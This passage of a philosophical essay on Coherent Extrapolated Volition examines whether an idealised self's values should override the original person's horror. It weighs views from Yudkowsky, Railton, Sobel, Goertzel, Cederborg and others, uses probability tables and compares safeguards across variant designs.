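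Most of the persuasion also wore off. Among people who rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Ordinary people seem to drift back towards their earlier opinions after a single conversation, which would limit how far a series of arguments could change their views. An extrapolated self that could rewrite its own motives after each argument might not drift back.

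## Whether the original person's horror counts against the result

Suppose the original Fred sees what his extrapolated self wants and is horrified. Yudkowsky asks whether people in Fred's position should be able to stop it, or, as he puts it, "should the past have a veto over the future?"

He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. Other white Americans might be appalled that federal law had decided for every state whether black people were people, instead of letting the whites in each state vote on it. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there.

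Yudkowsky thinks something about our own future is certain to horrify us too, because things will get better. People might abandon private property, legalize rape, or upload everyone to computers whether they like it or not. He isn't predicting any of these changes, only that something will shock us as much.

Yudkowsky's comparison with 1800 works partly because his readers already approve of abolition. If slavery had spread to every state by 2000, the abolitionists of 1800 would have been just as horrified, and they would have been right. Americans in 1800 also disagreed about slavery. Enslaved people had little reason to be horrified by abolition, so the veto that worries Yudkowsky would have belonged mostly to people who benefited from slavery or tolerated it.

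Armstrong gives the original person much more authority. He would change any path that led him to something like the world of rocks, and where his present values conflict badly with his extrapolated ones, he wants the present ones to dominate. One of his readers answered that the original Armstrong should have no vote on the outcome until he has gone through all the arguments, because his present values may already imply something he would find even more absurd. But going through the arguments may also change him, as in Carlsmith's example of the novel that turns altruists into egoists, so by the time he could vote he might no longer be the person who objected.

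### Horror as evidence

The original person's horror could be evidence, though not proof, that an extrapolation has failed. Suppose, for illustration, that extrapolation succeeds 80% of the time, and that the result horrifies the original person in 30% of successes and 90% of failures. Out of 100 extrapolations, 80 succeed and 24 of those cause horror, while 20 fail and 18 of those cause horror. So 24 of the 42 horrifying results are successes, and horror lowers the probability of success from 80% to about 57%.

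On these numbers, Fred should become much more suspicious of a result if it horrifies him, but most of the results that horrify him are still successes. Whether he should reject them anyway depends on how much worse it is to accept a failure than to reject a success.

His starting confidence also matters. If he had been 99% sure that the extrapolation would work, he would still be about 97% sure after the horror. Designers who are very confident in their method will therefore learn little from other people's reactions to it.

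If horror is certain whether the extrapolation works or not, it tells Fred nothing, and the probability stays at 0.8. But Yudkowsky claims only that *something* about a good future will horrify us. Fred can still learn from what horrifies him and why. Suppose 20 of the 24 horrified reactions to successes are reactions to something unfamiliar, and the other four are considered moral objections. Among the 18 horrified reactions to failures, suppose the numbers are six and 12. These figures are invented too, but they show how much the kind of horror can matter:

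| Original person's reaction | Successes | Failures | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No horror | 56 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Horror at something unfamiliar | 20 | 6 | 0.77 |
| Considered moral objection | 4 | 12 | 0.25 |

Horror at the unfamiliar barely changes the starting probability of 0.8, but a considered objection makes failure three times as likely as success. Fred can use this evidence only if he knows which kind of reaction he is having.

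### Telling the reactions apart

Sometimes Fred doesn't understand the result. Yudkowsky says he could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but would want a comprehensible reason for doing so, because otherwise he would find it hard to remember why he cared. Failing to understand a result doesn't give Fred a specific objection to it, but he may understand enough of it to have one. For example, he might not know why his extrapolated self wants a galaxy full of tiny machines, but still object that there are no people in it.

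Horror can also rest on a false belief. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged until they learn that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. Similarly, Fred may believe his daughter will die without the medicine, and so be horrified that his extrapolated self would give it to the stranger's child. If she would only be ill for an extra day, much of his horror may disappear when he finds out.

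Unfamiliar things can horrify people who have no false beliefs about them. Someone from 1800 might be shocked by the dancers on MTV and get used to them within a month. But people also get used to things they should have kept resisting, so if horror would fade, that is only weak evidence that it was misplaced. A better test is whether Fred objects to anything besides the strangeness.

A considered moral objection survives explanation, factual correction and time to think. If Fred objects to uploading everyone by force because they haven't consented, telling him that uploading is painless and reliable won't answer his objection. This kind of horror should worry designers most, but it isn't always right. A white American in 1800 might have had a considered objection to interracial marriage that no ordinary fact could remove. A realist could still call his objection a false moral belief, but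 an anti-realist would have to say something else was wrong with it.

Yudkowsky's more general answer to people who imagine a terrible outcome and say "Yuck" is that the extrapolation draws on the part of them that says "Yuck", not the part that imagined the outcome. So if extrapolation leads to something that horrifies the original Fred, his extrapolated self may still feel the revulsion but have found stronger reasons on the other side. Or the revulsion may be gone, either because it rested on a mistake or because some revision removed it for no good reason. Fred can't tell from his horror which of these happened, but the designers can use it to decide what to check.

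### Asking an ideal self for advice

Philosophers were arguing about idealised selves long before CEV, mostly to explain what is good for a person. The simplest proposal is that it is whatever the person wants. But as Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) point out in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, people may want to drink from a glass because they don't know it contains bleach. Looking instead at what they would want if they were fully informed causes a different problem. Someone going to the cinema should look up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of that person already knows and has no wish to look it up.

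The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this by treating the informed self as an adviser. He defined a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his actual situation with full information and no errors of reasoning (quoted in Shemmer 2011, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*). The informed self can therefore advise the moviegoer to look up the time without wanting to look it up himself.

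Railton's distinction between what an extrapolated self wants for his own life and what he wants for the original person's could prevent some horrifying results. An extrapolated Fred who had lost all interest in family life might still advise the original Fred to spend time with his daughter. An AI that copied the extrapolated Fred's tastes would get this wrong, and Yudkowsky's phrase "our wish if we knew more" could refer to either kind of wish. But asking for advice would not have helped Carlsmith, whose galaxy-sized self told him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

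Shemmer points out that Railton's definition doesn't specify how the adviser gets from his own desires to desires that suit the original person. The adviser might want leisure for himself and hard work for the original person, but nobody would conclude from this that hard work was good for the original person. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

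Shemmer instead proposes, as a minimal condition on advice, that the adviser must be able in principle to justify it to the original person, or at least to someone the original person has good reason to trust. Otherwise it is an imposition rather than advice. Suppose a fully informed Fred converts to a religion on evidence that permits the conversion but doesn't require it. He may want the original Fred to convert too, but if it would be unreasonable for the original Fred to do so, Shemmer thinks this limits what the informed Fred can justifiably want for him.

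If this condition were applied to CEV, the original Fred could not block a result just by recoiling from it, but he would still be protected from results that nobody could justify to anyone he trusted. Shemmer himself argues that even the best version of Railton's theory fails to match what people ordinarily mean by a person's good. The theory also concerns only what is good for the person receiving the advice, but Fred is horrified mainly by what would happen to his daughter.

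### Can a fully informed self speak for Fred?

Rosati (1995) doubts that such an adviser would have authority over the original person. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to them. If the woman has none, she may not care what her empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves it wants her to.

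The original person might also say that the adviser is not really her. Rosati doesn't think this is always a good reply. She allows that people can accept the adviser's authority if the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that made them look for a better one. Fred might want a wider view because he cares about his daughter and worries that he will make bad decisions for her. If his informed self no longer cares about her, he has a reason to distrust that self that he wouldn't have if the two only disagreed about schools.

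Rosati and David Sobel also question whether a fully informed adviser is possible. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) calls the approach unworkable. One difficulty is that some experiences rule out others. Someone who has had many kisses can't find out what a first kiss is like. Sobel also argues, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limits the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

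Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine. He also suggests that an account based on what people are *capable* of knowing might escape her objections. Fred's adviser would then have a human mind and might be easier for Fred to recognise, but would not know things that only a much larger mind could learn.

Muehlhauser and Williamson apply these criticisms to "personal CEV", the extrapolation of one individual. They think personal CEV has an easier task than Railton's theory because it only has to help an AI find out roughly what is valuable for a person, not define value. An imperfect adviser might still give the AI useful information, even though a definition that relied on one would fail.

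Sobel first objects that there would be too many advisers. Fred's informed self at 30 may disagree with his informed self at 60, and listening to only one seems arbitrary. Sobel also considers an adviser who lives every possible life in turn, forgetting each one before the next and remembering them all at the end. This adviser might misjudge the lives he remembers, or go mad.

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament in which the AI simulates versions of Fred extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and some of them vote and trade with each other. This would combine their views without requiring amnesia. But no member would have lived all the lives being compared, and if most paths led to madness, a randomly selected parliament could be filled with mad versions of Fred. One reader asked why a vote should settle conflicts within a person if people don't accept it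 as a final solution to conflicts between people.

Their model has more trouble with Sobel's last objection. After living at a superhuman level, the adviser may see the original Fred as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that Fred would be better off dead. The original Fred would be horrified, with good reason, because the adviser is judging Fred's life by how far it falls short of the adviser's own rather than by how good it is for Fred.

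In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky linked this error to the finding that people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. That pattern already leads to inconsistent preferences, so he expected a proper extrapolation to remove it. The extrapolated self would then judge Fred's life by how Fred would experience it. Another reader thought the obvious advice was to raise Fred to the adviser's level, since whoever created the adviser must already know how. This is kinder than killing him, but the original Fred might find it almost as alarming if he didn't want to become such a being.

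Yudkowsky also imagined himself as a heroin addict who would think heroin was an excellent idea. He did not want the addict's opinion to count as a reason to give him heroin. He suggested that an extrapolation should model how his *current* values judge possible future experiences, including the experience of having new desires satisfied, rather than simply adopt the future self's desires at full strength. Armstrong similarly refuses to credit values just because his own would turn into them. But Yudkowsky would still extrapolate, so a much better informed version of him might be the one judging heroin.

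### Why idealise anyone?

All these theories assume that an improved Fred has more authority than the actual one. The philosopher David Enoch asked why he should. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) explains Enoch's challenge using a watch. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a faulty watch would be right by definition and there would be no reason to repair it.

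Enoch thinks desires raise the same problem. If there are independent facts about what is good, Fred can improve his desires to track those facts better. But if his desires make things good, it isn't clear why anyone should correct them first. A theorist who idealises them only to avoid embarrassing results, such as that drinking bleach is good, is adjusting the theory to fit answers already accepted on other grounds.

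Sobel replies that people want things as they picture them, so when the picture is wrong, they don't in the fullest sense want the actual thing. To test carefully which ice cream someone likes best, experimenters might change the order of the flavours and let the person cleanse their palate. These precautions give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour without anyone needing to know beforehand which one should win. Full information does the same for desires about how to live. And if Fred has never tried butter pecan but would love it, hearing this needn't alienate him.

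Enoch wasn't satisfied and repeated the challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But even if Sobel is right, his argument supports only some of what CEV does. It gives a reason to correct false pictures, which supports much of "knew more", but no obvious reason to make Fred kinder, more consistent or more like his ideal self. Someone who wants those changes needs another justification, such as that Fred himself wants them.

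Sobel's reply also seems to give authority to some of Fred's horror. If a desire based on an accurate picture has special authority, an aversion based on an equally accurate picture should have it too. Fred's horror at a future he has misunderstood would count for little, but if he knows exactly what the future would be like and still hates it, his aversion meets Sobel's condition for authority.

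An AI designer could avoid Enoch's challenge by treating extrapolation as a way of finding something out, as Muehlhauser and Williamson do. The comparison with a watch then supports the designer, since there is a reason to improve the instrument. But the original Fred's reaction is also an instrument, though it may be much less reliable. When the two disagree, the designer can't dismiss Fred's reaction just because the extrapolation is usually more reliable.

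### Reasons that Fred would always reject

So far, Fred has been horrified without yet knowing everything. A thought experiment from an online discussion of metaethics removes that gap in knowledge. Suppose philosophers prove that people's overriding duty is to make as much helium as possible. Everyone checks the proof and understands it completely, but nobody can see anything appealing about helium.

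A realist who is also an externalist has to allow that this could happen. People would then have a reason to make helium even though they would reject it however much they learned. They might make it out of duty, or try to raise their children to like it, but they would remain alienated from the values they were serving. One participant said he would conclude that his motivations were broken and try to repair them. The person who had posed the problem found it strange that he could understand everything and still be cut off from what was good about helium.

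An internalist realist thinks that anyone who fully understood why helium mattered would come to care about it. An anti-realist who bases reasons on idealised concern thinks that nobody has a reason to make helium if nobody would care about it even with complete understanding. On either view, Fred's wisest self would agree with whatever Fred has reason to do.

The thought experiment also describes a prisoner in hell whose demon guards tell him that his punishment is just, though he can't see why. If he believes that full understanding would bring his values into line with what he should do, he can at least expect that he would then accept the punishment if it were just and wholeheartedly resist it if it were not. If externalist realism is true, the punishment might be just for reasons that would never matter to him.

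Unlike the helium makers, Fred has an extrapolated self who wants the result and may be able to show him what is good about it. But the extrapolated Fred might care about it only because his desires have changed, like the addict's. The original Fred would then understand his extrapolated self's enthusiasm but have no reason to share it.

### What a horrified Fred can conclude

For a realist, extrapolation succeeds if it gets the moral facts right, so the probability calculation has a clear meaning. Fred's horror is evidence against the result to the extent that his moral reactions track those facts. Street's argument about evolution gives some reason to doubt that they do, but it casts the same doubt on the extrapolated Fred's reactions.

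If we define the good by extrapolation, as Arbital does, a correct extrapolation of Fred can't be wrong about what is right for him. Fred's horror can still be evidence that the AI has modelled him badly or drawn a bad inference. It may also be a reason to reconsider the procedure. If Carlsmith is right that several ways of idealising Fred are equally defensible, and only one of them leads to a future that horrifies him, the designers could choose another without contradicting their theory. They would then be using his present values to help decide what counts as his good.

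An anti-realist who gives present values authority can count horror against the result when it reflects a considered objection, even if that objection isn't evidence of a mistake about anything else. If Fred understands the result and it conflicts with his deepest values, that is enough reason for him to oppose it. He should still correct any false beliefs, because otherwise he may be opposing something that isn't going to happen.

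One worry is that this makes Fred infallible. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, raises it against the view that something is wrong for a person only because they disapprove of it. If every attitude is automatically right for the person who holds it, nobody can make moral progress and there is no point in reflecting. One of Armstrong's readers made a similar point about an AI that never adopted values a person now finds objectionable. Under that rule, deeply racist people would stay racist, whatever they might have learned.

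Armstrong's position is less extreme, because his present values would override his extrapolated ones only in a large conflict, which leaves room for smaller corrections. But a racist in 1800 could adopt the same rule, and equality might conflict with his values enough for him to reject it. Armstrong could reply that he wants his own values to prevail, not the racist's. That is consistent, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept the rule.

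Yudkowsky tests his proposal by asking what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. He would want them to trust an extrapolation that included all of humanity, and not to shut it down after discovering that everyone ended up an atheist. He then tries to follow the same advice, which makes it hard for him to let his own horror decide whether to accept a result when he would not let theirs.

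An anti-realist can refuse to be even-handed and say that al-Qaeda's values are terrible and his own are not. Al-Qaeda programmers would say the same about his. If each side insists that its own horror should settle the matter, both have a reason to fight over who builds the AI, which Yudkowsky designed CEV partly to avoid.

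## Which versions of the proposal share the risk

Yudkowsky would tell the al-Qaeda programmers to trust an extrapolation of all humanity, but many other designs use the idea of an improved Fred. Some extrapolate one person, some let extrapolated people bargain, and some replace the computation with real people who take their time. A few leave Fred's values as they are. Two features of a design determine whether it could horrify him.

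### Two conditions

A version of the proposal shares the risk if it has two features. First, it changes Fred's values by idealised reflection, with no fixed limit on how far they can move. Second, it gives the changed values authority over the original ones, so the AI sides with the extrapolated Fred when the original Fred disagrees. Nothing in such a design rules out a result that horrifies the original Fred and that the AI carries out anyway. Moral discovery, the demand for consistency or repeated revision could each produce such a result, and the possibility of any one of them is enough for the argument.

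The argument is about whether a design allows bad outcomes, not how often they happen. A procedure with both features carries the risk even if it gives nearly everyone a future they like, just as someone who gives a friend full access to their savings takes a risk even if the friend never spends any.

It also allows a design to avoid the risk by limiting the change or by letting the original Fred refuse. One participant in the online debate would limit the change. He guessed that extrapolation gives fairly stable results for someone twice as smart who thinks for ten times as long, but has no single endpoint as the resources grow without limit, so he would stop while the results still made sense. With a veto, the extrapolation might still reach a horrifying result, but the AI would not act on it. So only versions of CEV with no such limit and no veto carry the risk, contrary to the claim that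 every version does. Bostrom's moral permissibility rule is one of the versions that carry it, since it lets humanity's CEV choose between the permissible actions.

The 2004 proposal includes something like a veto, but in every case the extrapolated people decide whether it applies. Yudkowsky writes that "if we scream, the rules change", and that they change in advance if we would predictably scream later. He calls this an escape hatch built into extrapolation itself. The AI would even shut down if it predicted that humans would not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them. But if the original Fred screams and the extrapolated Fred thinks he is screaming at a good outcome, the rules may not change.

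### Six ways to give an improved self authority

The simplest variant of the 2004 proposal extrapolates the values of one person, say Fred, so it needs no agreement between people. Its most cautious form changes only his beliefs. A comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes how this might work. The AI models how Fred makes decisions and separates his basic values from his beliefs about the world. It then replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. If Fred is thirsty and about to drink bleach, in the corrected model he chooses water instead.

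A procedure that stopped there would seldom horrify Fred, because it would serve the values he already has. But it assumes that his values can be cleanly separated from his beliefs. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, doubts that anyone can easily tell how a person whose goals are built on false beliefs would react to true ones, partly because the reaction depends on how other people react. If there are moral facts, the AI's more accurate beliefs would also cover them. Most versions of individual extrapolation also grant Fred's wishes about what kind of person to be.

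Nick Tarleton (2010) restated Yudkowsky's proposal for researchers in machine ethics, in a paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He would build a system to discover what goals people would, on reflection, want intelligent machines to have. The system is meant to extrapolate people's volition once and act on it, perhaps by producing a set of goals that people would be willing to give a superintelligence. Asking which goals to give a machine is narrower than asking what an improved Fred wants. The extrapolated Fred might care equally about every child and still think it unwise to give that goal to a machine. But a single extrapolation could contain many revisions, and Fred would judge the goals only after going through them.

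The parliament that Muehlhauser and Williamson suggested for combining versions of one person could also represent many people. Bargaining would stop a lone Armstrong 7 from getting his way, but every delegate would be an extrapolated self. If the designers gave the original Fred one seat out of a hundred, he could argue and trade votes, but he could not stop the other 99.

Paul Christiano's proposal is a form of indirect normativity, which means specifying a goal by describing a process that would find it. The AI would act on whatever goal a simulated person eventually wrote down, given an enormous amount of time and computing power. The designers would not have to define wisdom or kindness, because the simulated person would choose his own improvements. He would start with the original person's sense of what is horrifying, but he could spend a million years revising himself before he wrote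 down the goal.

Finally, some philosophers favour a long reflection, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then puts off irreversible decisions while real people debate what to aim for. Everyone who ended up with strange values would have reached them by living through the arguments, and people could refuse any step. But the debate might last for many generations, and someone alive today could find the outcome as shocking as Yudkowsky's Americans of 1800 would have found the year 2000.

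| Version | What changes | Who decides | Processes that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEV (2004) | Beliefs, reasoning, desires and social influences | Extrapolated people, where they agree | All three, and the procedure may rewrite itself |
| One individual | Beliefs alone, or also reasoning and desires | That person's extrapolated self | Mainly moral discovery if only beliefs change, otherwise all three |
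| Tarleton's account | Views about which goals machines should have | People as they would be after reflection | All three, within one extrapolation |
| Parliament of extrapolated selves | Each delegate's beliefs and values | The delegates, by voting and trading | All three, moderated by bargaining |
| Christiano's indirect normativity | Time and resources, then whatever the simulated person chooses | The simulated person at the end | Repeated revision, and the other two if he pursues them |
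| Long reflection | Whatever living people come to change | Later generations | All three, at human speed |

Moral discovery applies only if moral facts exist. Otherwise, the six versions differ mainly in how fast values change and how many people have to change together. Designers could give the original people a veto in any version, but none currently includes one.

### Keeping the values people already have

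Goertzel objects to extrapolation itself. He retells Yudkowsky's story about Fred and Steve, replacing the murder with a marriage. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy, but the real reason is that she reminds him of his mother. Fred also believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and hopes one day to become a being who feels no lust. An improved Fred would be disgusted by the marriage, so the reasoning that saved Steve also implies that Fred's volition does not include marrying Susie. Goertzel would be extremely wary of a machine that told him what he really wanted in this way, and he supposes most people would be too. He also thinks that growing past one's own illusions is part of being human, and that an AI that skips straight to the result takes this away.

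Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition, starts from people's present goals and beliefs. The AI searches for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to what people now hold, and evidence for the beliefs. The result would change as humanity changed. Goertzel would consider counting only the views people express in a reflective mood, which would exclude views expressed in a rage, but this idealises people far less than Yudkowsky's proposal does.

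The drawback of Goertzel's method is that it keeps people's present errors. He accepts that it would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would. A reader commenting on *[Link] A review of proposals toward safe AI* complained that the method leaves people's wishes for the death of outgroups unmodified. Other readers took aggregation to mean averaging. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, Goertzel tried to correct this reading in 2012 by describing the result as a "conceptual blend" of different values and perspectives. A blend might be more elegant than an average, but it could still include hatred.

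Aggregation also leaves some risk of horror, because it rewards consistency. Suppose the AI scores two candidates from 0 to 1 on consistency and similarity. A light repair of what people now believe gets 0.9 on both. Strict total utilitarianism gets 1 for consistency but only 0.4 for similarity. If the two criteria count equally, the light repair wins by 0.9 to 0.7. If consistency counts nine times as much as similarity, utilitarianism wins by 0.94 to 0.9, and Fred gets the crowded world Z without any extrapolation. Goertzel leaves the weights open, which he considers an advantage because different groups could argue for different settings. He suspects that CEV would have just as many adjustable settings if it were stated as precisely.

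Goertzel also noticed that the method of removing inconsistency matters. In experiments with a probabilistic reasoning system called PLN, he started with inconsistent beliefs and repaired them one at a time, replacing each with one that fitted the others better. The resulting beliefs were sometimes very different from the original set, even when a consistent set existed close to it.

Suppose Fred accepts the principle that only total welfare matters, along with five judgements that contradict it but not each other, such as that he owes his daughter more than a stranger's child. If he compares the judgements with the principle one by one and drops each that conflicts, he loses all five. If he had instead looked for the consistent set closest to his original views, he would have dropped the principle. Some of the change that consistency seems to require therefore comes from the method used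 to reach it, though no method could keep all five of Arrhenius's conditions.

A reader of Armstrong's *CEV* proposed an intermediate design called Constrained Universal Altruism. The AI works out what a group of people think and wish now, and what they would think and wish if they understood and reasoned as well as the AI does. It acts only on what the two have in common. The reader wanted to reassure people that their actual selves, and not just the AI's simulations of them, had some control. This design lacks the second feature, because the extrapolated Fred would have no authority to override the original.

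An AI that simply follows instructions would lack both. If Fred asks for box A, he gets box A, even though it is empty. One participant in an online discussion thought that following instructions was enough to make AI safe to use, since people could order an AI not to extrapolate their values to cases where they get tortured or killed for ethical reasons. But such an order would cover only the horrors people think of in advance. The AI would also carry out cruel or foolish instructions from whoever controlled it.

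Instructions to an AI can also bring extrapolation back. Someone suggested telling a language model to do what a particular person would have wanted after considering the matter carefully. Another reader pointed out that this reinvented CEV for one individual. A critic added that a model trained only to predict internet text would write whatever usually follows such a request online, which may well be fiction, rather than work out what that person would have wanted.

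### Does agreement remove bad endpoints?

Under CEV, the AI acts only when people's extrapolated values agree, a protection that is missing when it extrapolates one individual's values. If Fred alone comes to want a world of rocks, the AI does not act on that wish.

How much this helps depends on why people go wrong. Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of reaching the same horrifying endpoint. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten reach it is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the AI needs only seven of the ten to agree, the probability that at least seven reach it is about one in 110,000. Among billions of people, independent errors would almost never produce widespread agreement.

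If a single moral truth determines where all ten people end up, and there is a 10% chance that this truth is horrifying, then the probability that they all reach a horrifying endpoint is 10%, the same as for one person. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a common cause leads all ten to the same horrifying endpoint would be ten million times the probability that they all reach one independently, if each has a 10% chance.

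Extrapolated people could also agree for reasons other than moral truth. Humans share an evolved psychology, so an argument that misleads one person may mislead most others. The AI would presumably extrapolate everyone by the same method, so a method that gave too much weight to simple principles would bias everyone in the same direction. The clause "had grown up farther together" makes shared errors more likely, because the extrapolated people would influence each other and their conclusions would not be independent.

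Requiring agreement also blocks good results. If ten people each have an independent 60% chance of reaching the same good endpoint, the chance that all ten reach it is only about 0.6%. A strict requirement may therefore leave the AI with little to do, but relaxing it allows more mistakes.

Yudkowsky responded in 2004 by proposing that it should be easier to counter an agreement than to create one. The AI would need less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into such a range. Wishes that took more extrapolation to reach would also lose force faster as demands than as warnings. For example, if people's future selves would have an incomprehensible love of cheesecake, the AI shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with it now, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

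This would make it hard for extrapolated people to fill a galaxy with tiny machines, but it would do less to stop horrifying prohibitions. Suppose extrapolated people condemned a ritual that one small community holds sacred. Banning it would rule out only a small part of humanity's possible futures, so the ban would need comparatively little agreement. A ban on favouring one's own children would need much more, because it would affect almost everyone's future.

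Before he published these rules, Yudkowsky worried that they would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He decided that a strong enough agreement might have to be able to rewrite the starting process entirely. This would help humanity escape the programmers' mistakes, but it would also give the most power to near-unanimous agreements, which are the most likely to have a common cause.

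### Can agreement survive extrapolation?

Armstrong's *CEV* raises nearly the opposite worry, that there may be little agreement left. A Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian who behave alike at breakfast still vote differently and support different charities. If each could redesign the universe, ideology would best predict their choices, because neither practical limits nor dealings with other people have tempered their grandest ideals. Armstrong thinks one person's paradise would almost always be hell for the others. People draw on those ideals when they imagine who they wish they were, so he expects agreement to become harder the further the AI extrapolates.

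One reader replied that social life quickly makes people behave alike, but aligns their values much more slowly. If so, the agreement at breakfast was always shallow, and extrapolation would expose the disagreement rather than create it. Another parodied the hope that everyone who rejects one's own ideology had a bad childhood, bad maths or unnoticed contradictions, and would get over them in the CEV. A third expected extrapolated people to compromise on a joint goal instead of fighting, since people have become more cooperative over history. The reply was that CEV is an algorithm, not a continuation of historical trends, though its designers could use those trends.

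A defender of CEV argued that grand ideals would mostly not affect the calculation. He said the AI would model what a fundamentalist would decide in concrete situations that he would live through, if he expected his actions to have the consequences the AI expects. It would not tell him that God does not exist and then model him screaming that the AI is wrong. That might bring the fundamentalist closer to the polite man at breakfast. But the defender admitted that he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly when the proposal was new, and that he was still unsure how to weigh people's stated decisions against their urges.

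Armstrong would prefer to reverse the order, with the AI first finding the volition that people share now and then extrapolating it. This uses present agreement before people's ideals diverge, but it removes a protection against bad endpoints, because the AI would extrapolate one combined will and there would be no separately extrapolated people to disagree with the result. If that combined will had a 10% chance of reaching a horrifying endpoint, the risk would be 10%, even if ten people extrapolated separately would have gone wrong independently.

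If Armstrong is right, the original order makes a horrifying agreement less likely because it makes any agreement less likely. Any agreement that remained would have survived pressures that make people's values diverge, so something must have kept people in agreement. That could be a basic human need, such as not being turned into paperclips, or a mistake that everyone shares.

### Horror at what other people want

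Thomas Cederborg objects to CEV on different grounds. In his thought experiment, an AI extrapolates billions of people and lets them negotiate in a parliament. They settle on a world with a separate place for each heretic, designed to hurt that person. A heretic might find her own extrapolated values acceptable and still suffer because of what other people's extrapolated selves want to do to her.

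Cederborg attributes much of the risk to the rules of negotiation. Suppose that if the delegates can't agree, one of them is picked at random to decide everything, and one delegate in a thousand wants to torture heretics. If a heretic thinks torture would be 10,000 times as bad as losing her home, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is ten times as bad for her as losing her home. She will give up a great deal to avoid that chance, so wanting to torture her gives a delegate a threat to bargain with, which a delegate who wishes her well lacks.

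Cederborg concludes that an AI that does what a group wants is likely to be worse than extinction for the individuals in that group. This conclusion depends on how many people would still want to hurt others after extrapolation, and Yudkowsky hoped that such hatreds would cancel out. Cederborg proposes that the AI give each person, from the start, meaningful influence over which preferences about that person it adopts.

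This could protect the heretic without protecting Fred. If the extrapolated Fred holds the influence, he can consent on the original Fred's behalf to something that horrifies the original Fred. Protecting Fred from his extrapolated self would not protect the heretic, because some people already want to hurt heretics. Goertzel's aggregation largely avoids the danger to Fred but may leave the heretic worse off.

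One of CEV's defenders replied that the 2004 text is only a provisional attempt to describe the right goal, and that a design not worth aiming at isn't a properly constructed CEV. Cederborg answered with the example of a designer called John, who insists that his own version can't be a bad goal. Whenever someone describes a terrible outcome, John says that the AI must have extrapolated people badly. But John still has to build a particular machine, and his definition doesn't make that machine safe.

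The same reply would protect CEV from the worry about Fred, and would have the same drawback. If "CEV" means whatever procedure gives the right answer, no version of it carries the risk, but nobody has yet described such a procedure. The defender concluded, more practically, that an AI should treat any goal people can now write down as a stand-in that needs further improvement.

### AI systems that already reason about values

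Companies already have to decide how an AI should approach moral questions. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written for its AI system Claude, Anthropic declines to assume any particular account of ethics and calls ethics "an open intellectual domain that we are mutually discovering" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Anthropic wants Claude to approach moral questions with the same rigour and humility as empirical claims.

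An inquiry of this kind could lead to conclusions that nobody now expects, but it would not create the risk that Fred faces unless the AI's conclusions also overrode what people wanted. An AI could argue with Fred for years about what he owes his daughter without giving away her medicine.

Someone who proposed drafting a constitution for superintelligence went further, and thought people should probably be comfortable with a constitution that led to conclusions that conflicted with their present values. He compared this to the Quakers deciding that slavery was wrong when most people around them accepted it. Like Yudkowsky's comparison with 1800, the analogy is easier to accept because readers already agree with the Quakers.

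In a 2025 online discussion of gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could gradually lose influence as AI takes over their roles, two participants considered whether AI systems already extrapolate values. The first thought that repeatedly refining a set of conflicting values can lead to arbitrary results, including very bad ones. He recalled Scott Alexander's worry that a clever moral philosopher could lead him step by step to conclude that angry seagulls ought to peck out his eyes. Alexander would rather not engage in such arguments, and AIs will probably be better at them than any philosopher.

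But the same participant thought that existing AIs already do a lot of value extrapolation, and that the results sometimes seem surprisingly sane. He took this as a sign that people might get lucky, or that more of morality converges than he had supposed. The second participant agreed that extrapolated values can end up anywhere and doubted that morality converges. He thought this mattered little as long as AIs follow instructions, but he did not want to base alignment on CEV, which he considered a really bad plan by many people's current values.

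The first participant was reporting an impression, not a measurement. We would also expect sane answers whether or not values converge in the long run, because developers train their systems to give answers that people find acceptable, and most users ask about fairly ordinary things. An AI that gives Fred sensible advice about his daughter's homework has extrapolated his values only a short distance, to the kind of everyday question that Armstrong expects people to agree on anyway.

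## Safeguards and what each one costs

An AI that extrapolates Fred's values only a short distance will rarely horrify him, but it won't teach him much either. People who want longer extrapolations have proposed various safeguards. Most of these block some horrifying results, but they also block some moral growth, meaning changes that Fred would have been right to make.

### Listening for "no"

The first safeguard is Yudkowsky's rule about distance, which is how hard it would be to explain a wish to the original person. As distance grows, demands weaken much faster than warnings. An AI might therefore protect the cheesecakes that people's future selves will inexplicably value, but it would not urge anyone to eat more of them.

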